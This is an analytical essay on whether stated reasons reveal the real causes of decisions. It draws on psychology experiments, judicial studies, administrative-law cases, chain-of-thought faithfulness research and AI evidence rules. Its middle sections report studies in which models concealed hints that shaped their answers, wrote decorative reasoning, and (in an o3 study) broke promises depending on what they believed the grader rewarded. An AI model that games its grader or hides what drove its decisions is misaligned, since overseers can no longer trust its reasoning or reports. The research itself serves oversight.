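A reviewer of a clinical trial could settle on a rating first and then choose answers that produce it. The completed form might look the same as one from a reviewer with an open mind, and a program that checks the form would pass both. Stated reasons can justify a decision by showing that the facts and rules support it, or they can reveal what caused it. Professional standards mostly test the justification, but reasons are faithful only if they reveal the cause. In experiments, both people and AI models have given plausible reasons that left out something that influenced them.

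### Reasons that only have to hold up

Graders using Revised-IDEA give a doctor marks for the reasons in a note without checking that the reasons are accurate or that the doctor relied on them. Under *Bolitho*, expert witnesses can defend a doctor's decision with reasons that never occurred to the doctor. American appeals courts uphold a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the judge gave the wrong reason, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

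It is often sensible to judge a doctor's decision by the reasons given for it rather than by how the doctor reached it. A patient needs the right treatment, whatever first suggested it to the doctor. A reviewer can also compare the doctor's note with the medical record, but has no record of what the doctor was thinking. Asking the doctor may not help much, because people often don't know what influenced them.

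Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several demonstrations of this. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Cues like this raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

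People also named influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by applying a general theory about what usually causes such choices. Outsiders who only read about the experiments predicted much the same explanations as the participants gave. Such an explanation is correct only if the theory happens to fit the case. A grader can therefore expect written reasons to sound plausible whether or not they are true.

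The demonstrations have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who gave liking the Tide box as a reason may have been partly right, since the word pair was probably only one of several causes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, note that the article was much cited but no research programme was continuing its work. Choosing stockings is also unlike calculating a dose on paper, where a doctor surely knows which numbers they used. A doctor's account is more doubtful for steps that weigh evidence, such as deciding that one diagnosis is more likely than another.

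### Do judges decide first and justify afterwards?

Legal realists argue that judges often reach the result they prefer and then find law to support it. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay from the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, argues that judges sincerely describe their work as logical because they can't observe the processes that led to their conclusions, an explanation much like Nisbett and Wilson's.

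*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the most direct test. US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They received versions that differed in the precedent and in the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

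An examiner could have given each of those opinions a high mark. The influence appeared only when Spamann and Klöhn compared judges who had read about different defendants.

One reply to the realists is that the experiment was small. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that it had 31 judges, and that 91 students at elite law schools did the opposite of the judges, following the law and disregarding sympathy. The result may also depend on the case. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), judges in a different experiment, by Klerman and Spamann, did not favour the more sympathetic party.

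A study that Kahan co-wrote suggests that legal training protects against some biases. The cultural values of 217 lawyers did not influence their responses, while 284 law students were only modestly less biased than the general public. The researchers concluded that the lawyers' resistance to bias covers only decisions that involve legal reasoning. Law students looked less biased than judges in one study and more biased than lawyers in another, so generalizing from either would be unwise.

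Another reply is that having to write reasons can change the decision. Supporters of the practice expect it to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more closely (Katz and Zamir, 2025, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*). A judge might start with a hunch, fail to find a good argument for it and decide differently. That seems likely to happen sometimes, but the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also wrote reasons, and who the defendant was still made a large difference to their decisions.

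AI models did better on the same test. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o, and *Silicon Formalism* reports results for other leading models. Like the students, the models tended to follow the law and disregard sympathy. This is good evidence against sympathy as a hidden influence in this case, but a model could still be sensitive to other influences that the researchers did not test.

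### Holding an agency to its original reasons

*Chenery* set a stricter rule for government agencies than the one for lower courts. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. After the reorganization, those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no dishonesty, but it refused to let the managers exchange the shares for stock in the new company. It said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

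The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers then defended the order on another ground, the agency's long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to act on that basis, but the agency had not done so when it issued the order. The Court therefore sent the case back, holding that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on.

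Justice Black, one of three dissenters, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear and that the ruling would only make it "use more words". His view has some support in what followed. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, according to Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

An agency that writes down a convenient reason on the day of its decision would pass *Chenery*, which does not test whether the original reason was sincere. An overseer could apply the same rule to an AI agent by judging only the trace it wrote before it acted. A better explanation that the agent gives when questioned later may show that the action was defensible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

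### How the census pretext came to light

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court asked whether the stated reason for a government decision was the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He wrote in a memo that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

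The memo passed the usual test from *State Farm*. Five justices held that Ross had considered the evidence, weighed the risk that fewer people would respond, and explained his choice reasonably. But a different five held that the explanation was contrived. Chief Justice Roberts was the only member of both majorities (Willamette University, 2019).

The evidence came from outside the memo. Ross first filed a supplementary memo admitting that he had been considering the question for some time and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers then obtained more than 12,000 further pages of emails and other records, as well as testimony from officials. Together these showed that:

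- Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentioned voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw his own task as to "find the best rationale".
- Commerce staff first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
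- The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to its letter.
- After sending the letter, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts wrote that "no particular step in the process stands out as inappropriate or defective". An official is allowed to arrive with a policy in mind, look for support for it and have political motives in addition to the stated reason. But the evidence as a whole did not fit the only reason Ross had given. The Court sent the decision back without ruling that a citizenship question was itself unlawful.

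Justice Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action just because it doubted the stated reason. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons, and he warned that opponents of any major policy could now make similar accusations. His concern about evidence is reasonable, because a judge who already distrusts an official can find a suspicious pattern in thousands of emails. But if courts could never look beyond the memo, officials who must give reasons would have an incentive to invent good ones.

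Investigators rarely get 12,000 pages about one decision, and they can't change a fact and rerun the decision to see whether the official would have chosen differently. An AI developer can run this test on a model thousands of times.

### Altering a model's reasoning

In one kind of test, similar to the experiment with judges, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.

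Other tests interfere with the trace itself. Researchers have cut traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them and trained models to forget particular steps, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a simple example. A girl has five apples and buys three more, but the researchers change her purchase in the trace to seven, for a total of 12. The model then continues from the altered step:

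| How the model continues | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| She has 8 apples | The altered step did not affect the answer |
| She bought 3, not 7, so she has 8 | The model read the step and checked it against the question |
| She has 12 apples | The answer depended on the step |

The third response is the best evidence that the model uses its written reasoning, although it is the only one with a wrong answer. An overseer would probably prefer the second response, which shows that a model can use its written reasoning without relying on every line.

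Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences instead, testing 16 models. A step's *necessity* is how often removing it changes the answer, and its *sufficiency* is how often the model reaches the same answer from that step alone. They combine the two as

$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

On grade-school mathematics problems, the models differed enormously:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
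|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

On 486 medical questions, removing any one step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Removing a step changed o4-mini's answer more often, but its rate also fell on medical questions, to 24%. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when removing a step rarely changes the answer and writing out the steps doesn't improve accuracy.

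Low necessity is weaker evidence than it looks. In the medical example, a man has kidney damage and a mottled rash two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. A blood test also shows a raised count of one type of white cell. The model diagnoses cholesterol crystals blocking small blood vessels. Removing the step about the blood test doesn't change the diagnosis, but a good doctor would probably also reach the same diagnosis without the test, because the other findings support it.

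Kimi's results show the same difficulty. It solved 96% of the mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it answered directly, so the reasoning mattered. Yet removing a single step almost never changed the answer, possibly because the model recovered the missing information from another step or from the question.

Newer tests try to deal with this redundancy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and deletes all the later ones, so that they can't make up for the damage. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) intervenes so that, if the model really uses a step, its answer should switch to a particular new one. It also runs a standard faithfulness test on the same questions to see how far their results differ.

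### Right answers without useful reasoning

Training a model only on final answers might be expected to make its reasoning matter more, since good reasoning should help it find the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with small models. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tracks how the probability of the model's final answer changes as it receives more of its own trace:

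$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the trace in tokens (words or parts of words), $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer given the question and the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability given the whole trace. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the final answer is as probable at the start of the trace as at the end, CIR is close to 0.

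The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have another model work out an answer, first from the trace alone and then from the trace and the question together. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for right answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. They then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, it did about as well as before, which is strong evidence that the written steps had contributed little.

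Basu and Chakraborty concluded instead that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. But they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides training. They also classified Grok 4's reasoning mode partly by its behaviour, because its developer had not disclosed how it was trained, which makes their argument somewhat circular. Yu and colleagues measured the same model before and after training, so their study is better evidence about what outcome rewards do, at least in small models.

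### Learning the form or learning the grader

Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric does not solve this problem, because the marker still sees only the text. Suppose a rubric gives points for naming two alternative diagnoses and a finding against each. A model could settle on a blood clot as soon as it reads about a swollen calf, then add two standard alternatives with standard objections. It would earn full marks for a comparison that played no part in the diagnosis. In LEGIT, the Korean project, training on a legal rubric also made a model raise fewer of the issues in a case, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fuller reasoning.

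A model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because seeking the grader's approval and trying to do the task properly lead to identical behavior whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

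They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

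| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version that broke its promise only 9% of the time would have looked honest in testing, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. Reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. In related tests, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%.

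These graders were not marking professional arguments, and OpenAI's released models also receive safety training, so we can't infer from the figures how a model trained on a medical rubric would behave. But training on a written rubric also rewards a model for satisfying a grader, whose preferences are fairly easy to guess. A developer could adapt the experiment by teaching one copy of a model that its grader rewards caution and another that its grader rewards confidence, then comparing their diagnoses of the same patients.

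### Evidence of real gains

Training that targets the reasoning can still improve it. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and sufficiency had both fallen close to 0. They first trained the small model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one, o3-mini, and then trained it on right answers as before. With 64 examples to imitate, CIR ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65. Without any examples, CIR ended at 0.05 and sufficiency at less than 0.1. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

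The researchers also tried adding either measure to the reward for a right answer, with no examples for the model to imitate. Improving one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any restatement of the question and measured again.

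This result is encouraging because the model came to depend more on its reasoning and also wrote reasoning that others could follow. Studies of step rewards in law and in clinical trial reviews also found gains, but they measured correct answers and agreement with reference labels. Nobody seems to have measured faithfulness before and after training on a professional rubric. Yu and colleagues' puzzles also have answers that a program can check, unlike most questions in legal or clinical practice.

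### When is a sound argument enough?

For a single decision, a good argument is often enough, however the model reached its answer. Once a proof checker has accepted a mathematical proof, nobody needs to know how the model found it. If a doctor can check every step of a model's argument against the patient's record, and the argument rules out the alternatives, the doctor can act on it even if the model began with a guess. Justice Thomas similarly argued in the census case that the inquiry should have ended once the Court found Ross's explanation adequate.

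The view is less convincing when several answers are acceptable. Suppose two drugs suit 100 patients equally well, and a model recommends drug A for 80 of them, with a sound reason each time. A researcher then swaps only the manufacturers' names, and the model recommends drug B for 80. The manufacturer's name evidently decided most of the recommendations. No single trace contains an error, because either drug is acceptable, but a hospital that pays for the drugs would want to know that the name influenced the choice.

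An argument can also seem sound because of what the writer left out. A reviewer with the whole patient record can notice that the writer omitted a test result. But if an agent searches 5,000 documents and cites only the ten that support its conclusion, a reviewer could check all ten and still be misled.

The cause of a decision matters most when nobody will check the other decisions. An overseer who reads one trace in 50 has to assume that the model decides the other 49 cases in the same way. If the stated reasons had little effect on the decision, a good argument in the trace that was read is weak evidence that the model decided the others well.

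## Which laws already hold AI output to professional standards?

Few laws yet apply a professional standard to an AI's reasoning. Most ask how often the system is right, or whether the person using it checked its work. These five rules come closest:

| Rule | What someone has to examine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Whether the AI used a reliable method and applied it reliably | Not adopted |
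| US medical device law | Whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation | In force |
| Canadian judicial review | Whether the reasons for an official's decision are reasonable | In force |
| American Bar Association Opinion 512 | Whether a lawyer checked the AI's work | Advisory, since 2024 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Whether people can understand and override the system, and explain its role | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

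### Expert evidence without an expert

Under Rule 702 and *Daubert*, US federal judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, including one who relied on AI. But a police officer might run a face recognition program and tell the jury that it found a match. The officer isn't testifying as an expert and may not know how the program works. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) that Rule 702 does not obviously apply to such evidence.

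The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" offered "without an expert witness" that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting.

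The public comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted 59 comments on this rule, of which three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" could include emails and dashcam videos. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, replied that the rule covers only output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person, which normally excludes emails. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Capra said its purpose was to send them back to Rule 702.

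The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, argued that AI needs its own test because its reliability depends on factors Rule 702 doesn't mention, such as training data. Capra answered that the rule's requirement of "sufficient facts or data" is broad enough to cover biased training data. He also pointed out that with two tests, a court might exclude a program's output when an expert relied on it but admit the same output when no expert testified. This inconsistency is a good argument for keeping one standard.

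### The Justice Department's objection

The Justice Department told the committee that the rule was unnecessary because courts can already deal with machine output, for example by requiring a party to authenticate it or by excluding evidence that is more prejudicial than useful. Capra replied, convincingly, that neither rule directly tests reliability. Authentication requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the output is what the party says it is, and when judges weigh usefulness against prejudice, they assume that the evidence is true.

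The Department also said there were few real examples of the problem. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, disagreed. She told the committee that police witnesses already present the output of analytical tools they can't explain, and that trial judges often rule on it without a written opinion. A shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

Another objection was that Rule 707 would change what judges rule on. Under Rule 702, judges normally ask whether an expert applied a method properly to the facts of one case. The Department expected challenges under Rule 707 to be about whether a tool is reliable in general. A crime laboratory that won could face the same challenge from the next defendant, but if it lost once, defendants everywhere would cite the ruling against it.

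In its letter, the Department says each forensic laboratory has to validate its software with its own instruments, staff and intended uses, because a general study doesn't test how the software performs in those conditions. The same reasoning suggests why a general ruling would not be enough, since a defendant could object that even a good tool may have failed in their case.

### A revised draft with an uncertain future

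In May 2026 the committee revised the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

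The committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing this version. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* says the meeting is planned for 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which opposed the first draft, writes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the meeting is meant to evaluate whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to write it.

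It is not clear what the committee decided. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they continue, the revised rule needs another round of public comment. Capra had estimated that a draft published in August 2026 could take effect in December 2028, so one published a year later would probably not take effect until December 2029.

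### Did the model apply its method reliably this time?

The fourth requirement of Rule 702, a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case, is the hardest to apply to AI. A judge can ask a human expert how they got from the evidence to the conclusion, but often nobody can explain how an AI system did so. Under the committee's draft note, courts should find in most such cases that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate.

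An error rate is an average, though. Suppose a face recognition program gets 980 of 1,000 test comparisons right, an error rate of 2%. Forty of the comparisons used dark, blurred footage, and the program got 12 of those wrong. If the police have only dark, blurred footage of the suspect, the relevant error rate is 30%. The draft note partly deals with this by telling courts to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, but a judge can only allow for differences that somebody has noticed.

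In *Machines Like Me*, Jurs and DeVito (2024) argue that courts should exclude evidence from an AI system unless an expert can trace how it reached the specific conclusion. They also describe a program that learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background, because the husky pictures tended to have snow. It could do well on similar pictures but mistake a wolf in snow for a husky.

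Feigenson and Carney (2025), in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, think good independent testing could be enough. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or one with 100 safe flights and no explanation. Most people would choose the second. But those flights are good evidence about the next one only if the conditions are similar, and with the husky program nobody knew at first that snow was a condition that mattered.

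A court can also check the single run that produced the evidence:

- **The inputs and settings.** Did the operator use the right version of the program, and enter the facts correctly?
- **Repetition.** Does the program give the same answer again?
- **Irrelevant changes.** Does the answer stay the same when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph?
- **Relevant changes.** Does it change when someone alters a fact that should matter?

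In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a trust, an expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to help calculate damages but couldn't recall what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot an investment question on three computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general or as the expert had applied it.

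Repetition can reveal an unstable method, but consistent results don't show that the method is right, since the husky program might make the same mistake every time. Changing the background would be a better test of that program and wouldn't require understanding its internal workings.

A language model can also write out its reasoning, and an expert could check each step against the evidence. But Jurs and DeVito would require an explanation to reasonably represent what the system did, so a sound argument alone would not be enough. The practical solution may be for an expert to check the argument, adopt it and testify to it. The court would then assess the expert's reasoning under Rule 702.

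### When a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation

US medical device law also gives developers a choice between explanation and testing, though it is less explicit about it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

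1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

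The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains what the fourth condition requires. The developer should describe in plain language the software's purpose, the information it needs, how its method works, and the data and studies behind it. For each patient, the software should also show the facts it used and point out any that were missing. The FDA does not consider this enough when a doctor must act immediately, because the doctor would have no time to review the information.

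Suppose a program recommends a scan for the man who became breathless after a hip replacement. It lists his recent surgery, his swollen calf and a guideline on blood clots as its reasons, and shows that his oxygen level is missing from the record. A doctor can check all of this in a minute or two. If the program displayed only "scan recommended: 87%", the doctor would have no reasons to check.

The January revision also relaxed the 2022 guidance, which had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible, since adding poor alternatives to a list wouldn't help a doctor. But someone has to decide that no other option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees only one may be less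 likely to question it.

The fourth condition is the closest that any of these laws comes to requiring reasoning that a professional can check step by step, but it does not require the reasoning to be good. A program could meet the condition by clearly displaying a weak argument, and under the exemption the FDA doesn't review the argument before doctors use the program, so the doctor has to notice the weakness. The condition also doesn't directly test whether the displayed basis produced the recommendation.

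Software that fails the condition can still reach the market as a regulated device. Its developer may then have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, often with evidence of how well it performs. An opaque program may therefore face more official scrutiny than one that gives reasons, even if the opaque program is more accurate.

### Visa refusals prepared with software

Canadian immigration officers use a spreadsheet-based tool called Chinook, which displays information from many applications together and helps them write standard reasons for refusals. The government says that Chinook does not use AI and that officers make the decisions. Applicants have still asked the Federal Court to set aside refusals because of Chinook.

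In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Court upheld the refusal of a work permit. The judge accepted that AI had helped assemble the information, but found that an officer had made the decision. He held that the Court should review the decision for reasonableness under *Vavilov*, whether or not the officer had used AI. In later cases, including *Mehrara* (2024), the Court has likewise looked at the reasons given.

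This approach can catch some of the harm a tool causes. Suppose an applicant submits a letter showing that she runs a family business in her home country, but Chinook's summary leaves it out and the officer selects a standard sentence saying that she has weak ties there. A court can find the refusal unreasonable because the officer ignored important evidence, even if the court learns nothing about the software.

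Critics object that the tool's influence goes unexamined when the officer's reasons look adequate. A summary can affect which facts the officer notices, and suggested wording can make refusal the easier choice. Suppose software flags some applicants as risky, and officers refuse 60% of them but only 30% of otherwise similar applicants. Each refusal might cite a real weakness in the application. A judge who reads one file could not see that the flag had doubled the chance of refusal.

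The Court's position is reasonable, since judges don't normally investigate what influenced an officer who works without software, and an applicant whose refusal is well justified may have no claim to a different result. But software affects thousands of applications in the same way, and the government could measure its effect by hiding the flag from some officers. Applicants can't run that experiment. They may not even have the spreadsheet the officer saw, because the government has acknowledged in court that officers' working copies are routinely deleted.

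### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, concerns the conduct of lawyers who use AI. It advises them to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to check its work as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Lawyers remain responsible for what they give to clients and courts. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers.

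A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to review them all by hand if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. This is practical, but like a validation study in court, the test doesn't show that the tool is right in a particular case. A tool that summarizes 50 ordinary contracts well could still misread one with an unusual termination clause. A lawyer would be wise to check every step of a legal argument, because a single bad analogy can defeat the conclusion.

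### Oversight and explanation in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit and immigration. Developers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. If an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

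The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Canadian cases leave open the question of what the system contributed to a decision. The right to an explanation covers that question as well as whether the decision was justified. Its value will depend on how much courts and regulators expect an organization to know. An immigration office could truthfully reply that software flagged the application and an officer made the decision. To say how much the flag mattered, the office would have to compare what officers decide with and without the flag.
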